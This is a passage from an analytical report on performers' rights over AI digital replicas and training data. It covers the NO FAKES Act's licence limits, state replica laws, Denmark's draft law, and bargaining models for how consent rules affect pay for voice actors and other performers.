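Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer who has advised people in this position, told Mahieddine that her clients hadn't fully understood what they were agreeing to. She warns against "broad, perpetual and irrevocable" terms. A short licence with a list of forbidden subjects and a right to withdraw would have helped Lee a good deal. It would have helped someone in Yeates's position less, because he might have had to accept a lower fee to get those terms. Coy said that if he were more successful, he might be able to "have the ethical conversation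 with myself" about whether to sell his likeness at all.

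## Laws that limit what a performer can sign away

A clearer contract would not have helped Connor Yeates much, because he needed the money. Lawmakers can go further by forbidding performers to sell their likenesses outright, limiting how long a licence lasts, or voiding clauses that are too vague. Whether such rules get performers better pay or more say over their replicas depends largely on what companies can still ask for when they hire them.

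### Rothman's case against selling an identity

In February 2024 a House subcommittee considered two draft bills that would have created a federal right over replicas and let people transfer it permanently. In her written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the law professor Rothman (2024) warned that allowing such transfers could make things far worse for performers.

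Her example is Taylor Swift. If Swift's first label, Big Machine, had obtained permanent rights to her voice and likeness, it could have released new songs in her voice that she never wrote and sent a hologram of her on tour. It could even have sued Swift for recording and performing her own songs, because it would have owned the voice she sang them in.

Rothman's main objection to letting people transfer their publicity rights is moral. The law doesn't let people sell themselves into servitude or sell their votes, organs or babies, and she thinks it shouldn't let them sell their identities either, at any price. She cites a California court that in 2006 compared the transfer of a person's publicity right to involuntary servitude. She also thinks transfers harm other people, because audiences can't tell whether the person on screen approved the performance, and a market in replicas of famous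 dead people takes work from the living.

One of the drafts allowed transfers only by people who were over 18 or had a lawyer. Rothman replied that lawyers are expensive and "bargaining power often limited". A lawyer can explain to a young singer what permanent ownership means, but she may still have only one label that wants to sign her. The country singer Lainey Wilson said at the House hearing that she wouldn't have had the bargaining power to keep such rights when she started out. This comes from Rothman's own account, *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights* (2024), but it is still telling because Wilson had come to support one of the bills.

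The comparison with servitude seems right for a permanent transfer but too strong for a short licence, which is closer to an ordinary exclusive contract. Rothman would allow a licence only for a specific use or set of performances, and only if the performer keeps control over what the replica says and does. By that standard, none of the three actors who regretted selling their avatars could have signed their deals, because customers wrote the scripts. The rule would have kept Yeates's face out of propaganda for a military ruler, but he would also have lost his fee.

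### What the NO FAKES bill would allow

The latest version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which the Judiciary Committee reported in June, adopts Rothman's rule on transfers and a weaker form of her rule on licences. Nobody could assign the right to their own replica while they are alive, so Big Machine could not own the right to replicas of Swift's voice. Creditors and bankruptcy courts would also be unable to take the right.

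A performer could still license her digital replica exclusively and for every purpose the contract describes. A living adult's licence can last at most ten years. It must be in writing, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and she must sign it herself. The version of the bill introduced in May would have let a representative sign for her, but the committee removed that option for living adults. A child's licence needs court approval, can last at most five years, and ends when the child turns 18.

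These limits are weaker than they appear. A licence is "valid only to the extent" that it doesn't exceed ten years, so a 30-year licence is cut to ten years and the rest of it stands. A company therefore risks very little by asking for too much. The advertising clause that claims a performer's persona "in perpetuity throughout the universe" would last ten years, if it described the uses specifically enough to be valid at all.

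The bill doesn't restrict renewals. A label that negotiates a new album with a singer every three years could ask for a new ten-year licence each time, so the licence might never run out as long as she wants to keep making albums with that label. Many companies don't want ten years anyway. The avatar deals that Coy and Yeates regretted lasted one year and three years, respectively.

In the film example, the producer wanted a replica for a sequel. If the sequel comes out within ten years, the producer can describe it in the contract and get all the consent it needs when it hires the performer. The bill doesn't require the producer to ask for that consent separately from hiring her, or to pay a minimum fee for it, so her pay doesn't change.

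After a licence expires, a company may go on using a replica that is already part of a film, recording or image, on the terms of the expired licence. This makes sense for films, because a studio would be unlikely to make one if it had to withdraw it after ten years over a single replica scene. But it also gives companies a reason to stockpile material before a licence ends. Unless the licence forbids it, a game publisher could generate 50,000 lines of dialogue in the last month of its licence and use them for years.

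The rest of a contract can stay in force after the licence in it ends. A singer's recording contract, for example, may also forbid her to license her voice to anybody else. If that promise outlasts the label's own licence, she still can't license her voice to others, even though the label has lost its right to use it.

If a contract already covers the use of a replica, the bill would apply only if the contract was signed after the bill became law. It would therefore not help an actor who signed away perpetual replica rights in 2019, and companies have a reason to collect broad licences before Congress acts. An actor whose old contract doesn't cover replicas would be in a much better position, because the studio would need her consent after the film is made.

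The ban on assignment ends when the performer dies. Her heirs can sell the right, and the ten-year limit on licences no longer applies. The right lasts for ten years after her death. Her heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in all, if they show that her voice or likeness is still in authorised public use. The committee added that having an old film or album on sale counts as use. This makes renewal easy for the heirs of anyone with a back catalogue. It also adds to the supply of dead stars that worried Rothman.

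### The exemption for union agreements

None of the licence limits, including those for children, apply if a collective agreement "that addresses digital replicas" governs the licence. The bill sets no standard for what the agreement must provide, so in principle a single sentence letting producers keep replicas forever might be enough to remove the limits.

SAG-AFTRA's members would probably lose little if the ten-year federal limit did not apply to them. Their film agreement already requires a studio to get new consent for most later uses, which protects them more than the limit would. The main exception is consent that covers a named set of films. If an actor agrees to a trilogy and production takes 12 years, the federal limit would not release her after ten.

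There is a good argument for letting unions opt out. A union can refuse on behalf of everyone at once, which individual actors can't do, and it may sensibly give producers longer licences in return for higher fees. But the argument depends on the union being strong and its members agreeing with it. These conditions don't always hold. German voice actors, for example, refused to accept AI terms that their largest union had negotiated. I expect the exemption to do most harm where a weak union signs whatever a company proposes, because its members then lose protection that non-members keep.

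### Record companies as plaintiffs

Under subsection (e) of the bill, a performer can sue over an unauthorised replica, and so can anyone to whom she has licensed the right. A parent can sue for a child. If the performer is a singer or musician, a company can also sue if it has a contract for her exclusive services as a recording artist, or an exclusive licence to distribute even one work that captures her performance. A record company can therefore sue in its own name without asking her or holding a licence for her replica, while film studios have no equivalent right.

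This will often suit the artist, because her label has the lawyers to sue if somebody releases another "Heart on My Sleeve". Under the U.S. Senate text, an individual would owe $5,000 for each work and most companies $25,000, or the actual losses and profits if those are higher. An online service that makes no good-faith effort to comply can owe up to $750,000 for each work. But the money goes to whoever sues and proves an injury, and the bill doesn't require a label to share it with the artist. She has to rely on her contract for a share, as she does with the income from Suno.

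A label couldn't use the bill to sue its own artist for singing, because her own performance isn't a replica, so this part of Rothman's Swift example no longer applies. The position is less clear if the artist builds a model of her own voice and releases songs with it. Her own permission should be enough if she has kept the right. But if she has given the label an exclusive licence, the label also counts as a "right holder" and could plausibly argue that she needs its permission until the licence ends.

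The right to sue strangers strengthens a performer's position, especially if she isn't famous. Sage received $400 from Lovo and would struggle to prove how much work she lost to the clone. With fixed damages and a rule that a losing defendant pays her legal fees, she could threaten a lawsuit that a lawyer might take on.

One exception works against unknown performers. Nobody is liable for a "purely coincidental" resemblance to a person who has no public recognition, or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value, so the exception doesn't cover resemblances to stars. An image generator trained on thousands of faces may well produce one that looks like a particular background actor. It is unclear from the text whether that resemblance is coincidental if the actor's own face was in the training data.

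### The dispute over the licence terms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill mainly because it fears that platforms will remove satire and news, but it also thinks the bill would hurt performers. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the EFF in *Tell Congress*, said studios and labels are "almost certain" to make artists sign the new right away. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, quoted a letter in which the EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warned that a background actor who signs a release on set, or anybody who clicks through a website's terms, could find the right to their own face "in someone else's hands, for years, with federal enforcement behind it".

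The letter is right about the years. Mullin's own statement that people could see the right "transferred" is too strong, because even the May version barred assignment during life. The click-through example is also weaker than it sounds. A click might count as signing, since American law generally accepts electronic signatures, but the website would still have to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. The background actor is the better example, because her release could easily describe a use in enough detail to be valid, and she would still have to sign it or go home.

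Companies can already get broad rights to a performer's likeness by contract. The bill would also let a company with a licence demand takedowns and claim federal damages, which would make the licence more valuable and give the company more reason to insist on it.

Supporters think the limits on licences deal with the problem, according to Complete Music Update's *Music industry happy as NO FAKES Act progresses further in US Congress* (2026). *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games*, from the technology think tank ITIF, makes the argument in most detail. It says that the ban on complete transfers leaves performers in control and protects them against coercion.

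The ban protects a performer from losing the rights to her voice for life because of something she signed at 19. It does much less to prevent coercion, because a producer who can turn away anyone who refuses a permanent transfer can also turn away anyone who refuses a ten-year licence. The EFF has the stronger argument on this point. But its preferred alternative, looking first to existing remedies, would leave perpetual licences legal in much of the country, and a performer with no bargaining power is better off with a ten-year limit than with no limit.

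Both the performers' union and the record labels support the bill. SAG-AFTRA's open letter in favour of it had drawn 16,000 signatures by mid-June, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. The labels' trade body is just as keen, and RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* calls the bill "measured" and "vetted". Both sides oppose unauthorised clones, but labels would probably be less enthusiastic if they expected the licence limits to cost them much.

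Congress has not passed the NO FAKES Act. The current version is the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, though Senator Ted Cruz questioned even then whether it protects parody well enough. On September 30 he alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It met another objection on November 17. Four days later the head of the talent agency CAA was still calling on Congress to pass it (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

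### Lawyers and unions in California and New York

At least three states, California, New York and Illinois, already limit replica clauses in much the same way. California's AB 2602, passed during the video game strike, became section 927 of the state's Labor Code. It covers clauses that let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. It makes such a clause unenforceable for new performances made since January 1, 2025, but only if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer also lacked proper representation.

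A performer counts as represented if a lawyer negotiated the replica rights for her and the commercial terms are set out clearly in a document she signed or initialled. Negotiation by an agent who isn't a lawyer is not enough. She also counts as represented if a union represents her under a collective agreement that expressly addresses replicas.

| Description of the uses | Lawyer or qualifying union agreement | Neither |
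| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonably specific | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| Vague | Enforceable | Unenforceable |

*AI Is Rewriting the Rules on Likeness*, a guide from the law firm Lathrop GPM, warns companies that generic consent language is no longer a safe default. That is good advice for a company hiring performers who have no lawyer, but the same language can still bind a performer who has one.

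A voice actor who signs a clause letting a company use her replica "for any business purpose" can probably get out of it if she had no representation. She probably can't if she hired a lawyer, even if the company refused every change the lawyer asked for. This rule rests on the assumption that a represented performer can look after herself, which Rothman rejected in her testimony. The assumption is reasonable for a star whose lawyer can walk away from the deal, but for a newcomer, the main effect of having a lawyer may be that the clause becomes enforceable.

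A company can satisfy the statute by writing a longer description. The description has to be specific but not narrow, so a clause could list forty uses and comply even if no lawyer was involved. The performer would at least know what she was selling, which can raise her price, but she would have no new alternative to signing.

This kind of law also covers only replicas that replace work the actor "would otherwise have performed in person". An avatar that reads thousands of scripts a year doesn't clearly meet that condition, because no one could have read them all. Coy might therefore have found it hard to use such a law even if his contract had been vague.

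New York's counterpart, in its General Obligations Law, has applied since the same date and uses essentially the same test. It makes an offending clause void as contrary to public policy. Neither statute would have helped Lehrman and Sage much, because Lovo never asked them for a replica clause.

Under the federal bill, having a lawyer would no longer remove the need for a reasonably specific description. Every living adult's licence would need one unless a union agreement applies. All three state laws would probably remain in force, because the bill preserves state-law claims about replicas if those claims existed on January 2, 2025. States would have less room to create stronger claims later, because the bill would override most new ones where the replica appears in an expressive work such as a film or a song.

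### Denmark's draft law

Denmark has proposed a broader right with fewer limits on contracts. The draft would require a performer's consent to publish a realistic digital imitation of her performance, and this protection would last until 50 years after her death. *A new sense of self*, an article by the intellectual property firm Dennemeyer, describes a second provision that would cover the personal characteristics of people in general. It would also apply to foreigners, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation.

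That text gave a starting date of March 31, 2026. By January, the European Parliament's research service expected the law to take effect in July (EPRS, 2026). The European Commission sent Denmark comments on the draft in February. The law was still a draft on June 1, when the Commission's IP Helpdesk described it in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

The right would give a Danish actor a clear claim, which British actors lack, against a stranger who made a digital replica of her. It would protect her less against an employer, because the performers' provision sets no maximum length for a licence and applies the Copyright Act's general rules on contracts. Under those rules, she could probably sign away this right along with her others, and a producer could ask for all of them on the day she is hired.

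Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* criticises the Danish bill and a similar Dutch one for treating deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity". It argues that rules meant to protect privacy and reputation belong in privacy law. This is persuasive for most people, who don't want to be imitated at any price. But many performers do want to sell a replica and need a right that a buyer will pay for, although making that right easy to sell also makes it easy for an employer to demand.

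Even a well-drafted Danish law would have limited reach. EPRS points out that it would apply only in Denmark, so large platforms could block a replica there and keep showing it elsewhere.

### How time limits have worked before

Some older American laws let creators reclaim rights they have signed away. Under section 203 of the Copyright Act, an author who has transferred a copyright can take it back after about 35 years, whatever the contract says. Victor Willis, the original lead singer of the Village People, used this right to recover his share of songs including "Y.M.C.A." By then the songs' value was clear, though nobody could have known it when he signed.

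An author's right to take back a copyright she has signed away has large gaps. She must send notice at least two years ahead and within a set period, or she loses the chance. The right doesn't cover works made for hire, a category that includes most Hollywood films, and record companies have long argued that it includes most albums. An actor generally has no copyright in the film to take back.

The NO FAKES clause on expired licences closely resembles one in section 203 of the Copyright Act. Under section 203, when an author ends a transfer, a company can keep using a film it has already made from her book, but it can't make another. The Copyright Act states the limit on new works explicitly, while the NO FAKES bill leaves readers to infer it. Adding the same words to the bill would remove some doubt about what a company can do with a voice model after the licence ends.

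Under California's seven-year rule, a company can't enforce a contract for personal services against a worker for more than seven years. Warner Bros. tried to hold the actress Olivia de Havilland for longer by suspending her when she turned down roles and adding the lost time to the end of her contract. In 1944 a court ruled that the limit meant seven calendar years, and she was free to leave.

Record companies later won an exception that, since 1987, has let them claim damages from an artist who leaves after seven years without delivering all the promised albums. When the band Thirty Seconds to Mars relied on the seven-year rule in 2008, its label sued for $30 million. The two sides settled, and the band signed a new deal with the same label. The right to leave helped the band even though it stayed, but only a successful band could have withstood the lawsuit.

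The surveys of European musicians and actors found that creators often don't use rights they have to claim. A ten-year limit on replica licences would avoid much of this problem, because the licence would end without anyone having to send a notice or confront an employer. The performer would still have to find out if the company kept using the replica after the licence ended.

Time limits also move money between performers. Suppose a label offers each of twenty unknown singers 1,000 for permanent rights to her replica, when nobody can tell yet which of them will succeed. If the law limits the rights to ten years, the label might offer each singer 300. Suppose one singer becomes famous and sells the rights again for 50,000 after the ten years, while the other nineteen find no buyer. The singers as a group are 36,000 better off than under the permanent deal, but those nineteen each received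 700 less, when they were young and may have needed it for rent.

Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the purpose of the limit. It prevents the outcome Rothman feared, in which a star spends her career competing with a replica of the voice she sold as a teenager. It also gives bargaining power to anyone who becomes hard to replace before the licence ends. A background actor gets her scan back after ten years too, but it probably gives her little bargaining power, because it shows a younger face that audiences don't remember.

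## How consent affects the supply of AI training data

A background actor who gets her scan back after ten years, or who never agreed to a scan, may still have helped train the system that replaces her. Her right to refuse a replica doesn't stop a developer from using her recorded performances, along with those of thousands of other people, to teach a model how people move and speak.

### Who decides about training

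Under SAG-AFTRA's film agreement, as in the record labels' deals with Suno and Udio, whoever owns the recordings mostly decides whether they can be used for training. Even if an actor refused every replica clause, a studio that owns her films could still license all of them to an AI developer.

Developers sometimes don't need a licence to train on a work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) explains that EU law lets a developer analyse works it can lawfully access unless the right holder has objected. If an actor has transferred her rights to a producer, the producer decides whether to object. In the United States, this depends on whether training counts as fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. One federal court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, while another rejected the defence in a case brought by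 the information company Thomson Reuters. Both cases were about text, so they leave much unsettled for films and songs.

Objecting is also hard in practice. The usual method is a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers should avoid. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that the website's owner controls this file, that crawlers often ignore it, and that no singer can reach every site with a copy of her song. An objection has little effect once a model has learned from the recording. The developer can also train its next model on output from the first, and by then nobody can trace whose performances made that output possible.

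Most performers can't tell whether their work has been used to train AI without their consent. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government's impact assessment of possible changes to copyright law, cites two surveys on this. In one, 99% of creators said their work had been scraped without consent. In the other, only 22% of artists had identified such a use, and 63% were unsure. The second result is more plausible because developers rarely publish lists of their training data.

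According to the same impact assessment, most reported licensing deals are between large right holders and large developers. In 2024, four American AI companies made all of the about 14 major deals in which the seller had a British parent company. The government says it is often unclear whether freelancers get any of the money.

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 public data deals, only six of which mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. The deals with published prices totaled $677.3 million, but the only published figure for a revenue-sharing deal was $2,500. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) found that seven of 24 deals paid the original creators.

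These counts are rough. Jia and colleagues found no price for 57 of their 73 deals, so creators may have received money that nobody reported. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's 24 "deals" include a company takeover and a legal settlement. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, also report about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. News publishers are the most common sellers in Jia and colleagues' list. Film and music companies might share more of the money with creators than newspapers do, though there is no public evidence of this.

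### Why a single refusal is worth so little

Even if the law let each performer keep her recordings out of training, her refusal might give her little bargaining power, because other people's recordings would work nearly as well. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how a similar problem drives down the price of personal data on online platforms.

They begin with two very similar users. Information about either is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells her data. The platform can then infer most of what it wanted to know about the second user, who has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But his data reveal just as much about her, so she can't charge much either. The platform gets both sets of data for close to zero, even if the second user values his privacy highly.

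A data externality is the effect of one person's sale of data on somebody else, and it is larger the more alike the two people are. In another version of the model, both users value their privacy at 1, and either would get 0.50 by selling alone. If the correlation between them is 0.9, each gets only about 0.22 when both sell, so the platform pays less for two people's data than it would have paid for one person's. It can profitably buy from both even if they value their privacy at 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

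For performers, the main harm from other people's recordings is competition. Suppose a developer needs recordings from any 20 of 50 suitable voice actors to build a synthetic narrator. The dataset is worth 1,000 to the developer. Each actor would license an old recording for 10, which just offsets her dislike of the idea. If the developer approaches them one by one, nobody can hold out for more, because 30 others could take her place. The developer pays 200 in total and gains 800.

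If the 50 actors bargained as a group, the developer would have nobody else to go to, and the actors could get up to 1,000. They would get 600 with half of the gain, or 360 with the 20% bargaining share from the film example, which is still much more than 200.

Now suppose the synthetic narrator will cost each of the 50 actors 30 in lost work, including the 30 actors whose recordings the developer didn't buy. Together they lose 1,500, more than the dataset is worth. Each actor will still sell for 10, because if she refused, the developer would buy from someone else and she would lose the work anyway. She therefore has no reason to include that loss in her price.

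A group that could refuse on behalf of all 50 actors would want at least 1,700, to cover the lost work and the 200. The developer wouldn't pay that, so it wouldn't build the narrator. In this example, joint bargaining would leave the actors 1,500 better off, even though they would earn no fees.

Such a group would be hard to hold together. The developer needs only 20 recordings, so at least 31 of the 50 actors must refuse. If exactly 31 do, the developer can buy 19 recordings for 190 and offer up to 810 for the last one. Any of the 31 would be far better off taking the money, and the other 49 would lose their work anyway.

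Alejandro Graue, an Argentine voice actor, made a complaint that reflects this argument. In early 2023 he discovered that an AI voice had replaced him on a YouTube channel. Fortune (2023) reported that he blamed the actors who were lending their voices to a technology that would "eventually render all of us obsolete". Like the 30 actors, he lost work without selling anything.

The example exaggerates by assuming that an actor's own recording does not add to her loss. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, every sale reveals at least a little more about the seller, so if all users value their privacy highly enough, they will ask for more than the buyer will pay. That is one reason they find only limited inefficiency when users are identical. A real voice model probably falls between these two cases. An actor with a rare accent would make the voice model noticeably better at her own kind of work,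 so she has a reason to charge more and a better chance of getting the higher price.

Part of the 1,500 is not a loss to society, because publishers and advertisers save that money by hiring fewer actors. If they save enough, the narrator may be worth building. But individual consent gives the actors no way to claim a share of the savings.

### What developers pay for recordings

Existing recordings are cheap. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report prices of €0.30 to €2 for a track by an independent musician and $1 to $4 a minute for video. At the higher rate, an hour of footage earns its owner $240, which the owner may or may not share with the people on screen. By contrast, Microsoft paid $5,000 for each HarperCollins book it licensed, and the author got half.

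New recordings cost more, because a developer has to persuade somebody to make them. Job adverts give some idea of the rates. FilmLocal's *Voice Actor* offers the lowest rate, which depends on experience and location, and Casting Callback's *In Person Voice-Over Paid Casting Call* offers the highest. OpenTrain, Handshake's *Improv Actor* and SEO for Jobs' *Remote* are in between. The Recording Club, a Los Angeles studio, instead advertises a typical total for each voice, combining $30 an hour with a licensing fee.

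| Work | Advertised pay | Advert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording scripts and checking AI speech | $6 to $65 an hour | FilmLocal |
| Voice acting from home | $20 to $50 an hour | OpenTrain |
| Improvised acting | $74 an hour | Handshake |
| Professional voice recording | Up to $250 per finished hour of audio | SEO for Jobs |
| Speaking in a regional American accent | $325 an hour, for four hours | Casting Callback |
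| Fifty recorded hours in one voice | About $6,510 in total | The Recording Club |

Much of this work pays better than ordinary acting jobs, for which American actors earned a median of $29.05 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That makes it easy for developers to find people who will consent. But the jobs are often short, and a finished hour of audio can take several hours to record. As one would expect from the 50-voice example, none of the hourly rates depends on how much work other actors lose to the finished model.

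The terms vary as much as the pay. The Recording Club offers to pay for a lawyer to read the contract. The Casting Callback advert is for a non-union job and requires a release form for "voice technology research", which is worryingly similar to what Lovo told Lehrman.

A few people do much better. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes an artist who recorded for one day and now has what she calls a fully passive income. In two months she earns more than The Recording Club typically pays for fifty recorded hours. Her success shows how valuable continuing payments can be, but one person's earnings are weak evidence of what the next fifty people to offer their voices would get.

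### Performers hired to train models

Companies were hiring actors to provide AI training data before most unions had terms on it. In July 2023, the month the Hollywood actors' strike began, the AI company Realeyes started recording actors in Los Angeles for a project with Meta to make computer-generated avatars seem more human. Quartz reported that the pay was $150 an hour. Guo (2023) wrote in *How Meta and AI companies recruited striking actors to train AI* that some actors took part for as little as $300.

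The job advert promised in bold type that "your individual likeness will not be used for any commercial purposes". This may have reassured actors who were on strike partly over replicas. But the contract asked them to give up certain rights "in perpetuity", according to No Film School. One actor said that Realeyes used "likeness" broadly, with no agreed definition. At one session the actors learned only on set that their faces, voices and movements would be used to train AI.

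Even if Realeyes and Meta fully kept the promise, an avatar trained on all the actors to look sad or surprised could still compete with them for work. Many actors also had no other acting work during the strike.

Demand for this sort of work has grown since then. Semafor reported in 2026 that the data company Handshake was looking for "actors, improvisers, and performers" to help language models understand emotion, and that demand for its services had tripled since the previous summer. heise online's *Actors to train AI in emotions* adds that Handshake has been accused of withholding some payments, and that people who work for its competitor Mercor have complained of falling pay.

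Performers' one real advantage is that consent is much harder for developers to avoid with new recordings than with old ones. A developer can copy an old film without asking the actor, but it can't make her improvise an argument for an hour unless she agrees. This still doesn't give her much power over the price if plenty of other improvisers want the job.

### Whether refusals reduce the supply

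Website owners have become less willing to let developers take material for free. The UK Government cites an estimate that 79% of top news sites use some form of protection against AI scraping, though it adds that only a minority of all sites are fully protected. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has started blocking AI crawlers by default unless the developer pays.

A company that restricts access to freely available material can then sell it. Reddit barred crawlers from taking its users' posts without authorisation and made deals with Google and OpenAI. Jia and colleagues put the value of its data licences at $203 million by early 2024, none of which went to the users who wrote the posts. A studio or video platform that restricted access to its recordings could likewise license them without paying the performers who appear in them.

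There don't seem to be comparable measurements for films, songs or voice recordings. Blocking may also have less effect than the figures suggest. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and text. YouTube's terms restrict AI training by outsiders, but Suno has admitted taking audio from the site.

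A developer can also lose a fair amount of material without much harm to its model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that the performance of language models typically scales with the amount of data raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. By that rule, losing a tenth of the data would reduce performance by only 3% to 5%. Speech and video models may behave differently, and the loss also depends on which data is missing. If every speaker of a dialect refused, the model would probably be bad at that dialect, however many other voices were in its training data.

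Licensing can also improve data quality. A buyer of scraped recordings may not know who is speaking, whether the labels are right or whether the real owner will sue. Buyers also can't judge a dataset without examining it, and once they have, they can copy it, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out. Sellers with a reputation to protect can reduce these problems, which helps explain why developers pay for data when similar material is free.

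AI developers can license music on a large scale, and not only from record labels. In 2025 SourceAudio, which supplies music for film and television, made a multi-year deal worth $10 million to provide songs already cleared for AI training. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list ElevenLabs among the buyers and record that the deal pays creators. The deal covers millions of tracks, so the average can't be more than about $5 a track over its full term, and performers may have to split that with the track's composer and publisher.

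These deals suggest that requiring the owner's permission wouldn't end the development of music models. They are weaker evidence about requiring every performer's permission, because SourceAudio and the labels could each clear an enormous number of recordings in a single negotiation.

### Opt-in, collective licences and statutory payment

Under individual opt-in, a developer may train on a recording only if the performer agrees. This respects her wishes better than any other rule. It could also remove a lot of material from the supply, mostly because of paperwork. Hutiri and colleagues note that one track can involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer and sound engineers. If each track needs permission from five people, and each person has an 80% chance of replying and agreeing, the developer can use only about a third of the tracks. The performers who agree have little to gain, because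 the developer can replace any of them.

Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI division, propose a second check when somebody uses the finished model. A singer could allow her style in educational videos but forbid it in advertisements, and the system would compare each request with her conditions. This would help against imitations but do less about synthetic competitors, because a customer who asks for "a warm Scottish voice" isn't asking for any particular performer.

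Under a collective licence, an organisation negotiates for many performers at once. Developers would get a large supply of training data from one deal, and performers would get some of the bargaining power that the 50 voice actors lacked. British authors and publishers are developing such a licence for AI training, according to Kochetkov, but it is for written works. The French newspaper *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure.

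A performers' organisation would face two obstacles that the journalists didn't. Many of its members have already assigned their rights, so it would have little to license unless the law gave some of those rights back. A developer could also look for recordings from non-members, foreign libraries or free public datasets. The organisation in the 50-voice example needs 31 members before it can stop a developer, and a real one would need to cover a large share of the world's usable voices.

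Under a statutory payment system, developers can train on recordings without performers' consent but must pay a set amount, which collecting societies divide among performers. Some countries already have a similar system for private copying. Statutory payment for training would keep the supply of data high and could reach performers who assigned their rights long ago, as long as the law prevented studios and labels from claiming the money. But a performer who objects to training at any price could not refuse, and politicians or a tribunal would set the rate she is paid.

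The table uses the 50-voice example to illustrate the differences. It assumes that the organisation gets half of any gain and that the statutory payment is 600. The last two columns show the actors' combined gain or loss after subtracting the value of their lost work and, for each of the 20 actors, 10 for her dislike of having her recording used.

| Rule | Fees paid | If each actor loses 10 in work | If each actor loses 30 in work |
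| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual opt-in | 200 | −500 | −1,500 |
| Collective licence for all 50 | 850, or no deal | +150 | 0, because there is no narrator |
| Statutory payment | 600 | −100 | −1,100 |

The collective licence does best because the organisation counts the losses of all 50 actors and can refuse a deal. If it covered only the actors who wanted to sell, it would have no reason to consider the others. Statutory payment does better than individual opt-in here because the statutory rate of 600 is more than 200. At a rate of 150, individual opt-in would do better.

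A high enough statutory payment could also stop the developer from building an AI narrator that does more harm than good, since the developer won't pay more than 1,000. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about taxes on data. A different tax for each person could in principle produce the best outcome but would be impractical, while a uniform tax helps only under some conditions. A single statutory rate for all recordings might likewise be too low for narrators, whose work a model can largely replace, and too high for opera singers.

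Any of the three rules would have less effect if it applied in only one country. The UK government doesn't know of any training of the most advanced general models in British data centres, so a licence requirement for training in Britain would not cover most of that training. One option in the government's impact assessment would also cover models trained abroad and sold in Britain. This could increase payments to right holders, but the government warns that some developers might delay their products or leave the British market. The government no longer has a preferred option, but a House of Lords committee urged a "licensing-first" approach in March 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026).

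### Whether consent rules favour big companies

Critics of licensing argue that it would mainly help companies that are already large. Jurcys and Fenwick quote President Trump as calling it "not doable" to pay for every work used in training. A company like Google can afford to negotiate hundreds of licences, but a start-up probably can't. Established developers also have models that they trained before they were required to ask permission, and they can use output from those models to train new ones. Developers would find it worthwhile to negotiate with a label that has a million recordings, but not with a session singer who has forty. Jurcys and Fenwick report a similar worry that transparency rules may help major right holders enforce their rights while leaving individual creators out.

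The market is already concentrated, even though training doesn't yet require a performer's consent in most places. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected. The UK Government estimates that worldwide revenue from AI training datasets was about 1% of investment in AI in 2024, and lists research staff, hardware and energy as the main costs of training. The 1% figure understates what full licensing would cost, because it leaves out the data that developers took for free. Even so, free data alone won't help a start-up catch up with OpenAI if it can't afford the hardware.

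For smaller, specialised developers, the cost of negotiating is a bigger problem than the price of the recordings. At the rates Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report, 100,000 independent music tracks would cost between €30,000 and €200,000, which a small company might well be able to afford. Finding and persuading 100,000 musicians would cost far more. A collective licence with the same published rates for every developer would remove most of that cost, and so would statutory payment.

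The critics have a stronger case about catalogue owners. A rule that requires only the owner's consent gives studios and labels something new to sell but gives performers no claim on the proceeds. Dropping the rule would also leave performers with nothing from training, since developers would pay nobody. Performers would do better if the law kept the requirement and entitled them to a share of each licence fee, with no option to sign that right away. The share would be small for most of them, because each model is trained on so many people's work, and it wouldn't make up for work lost to a good synthetic narrator.
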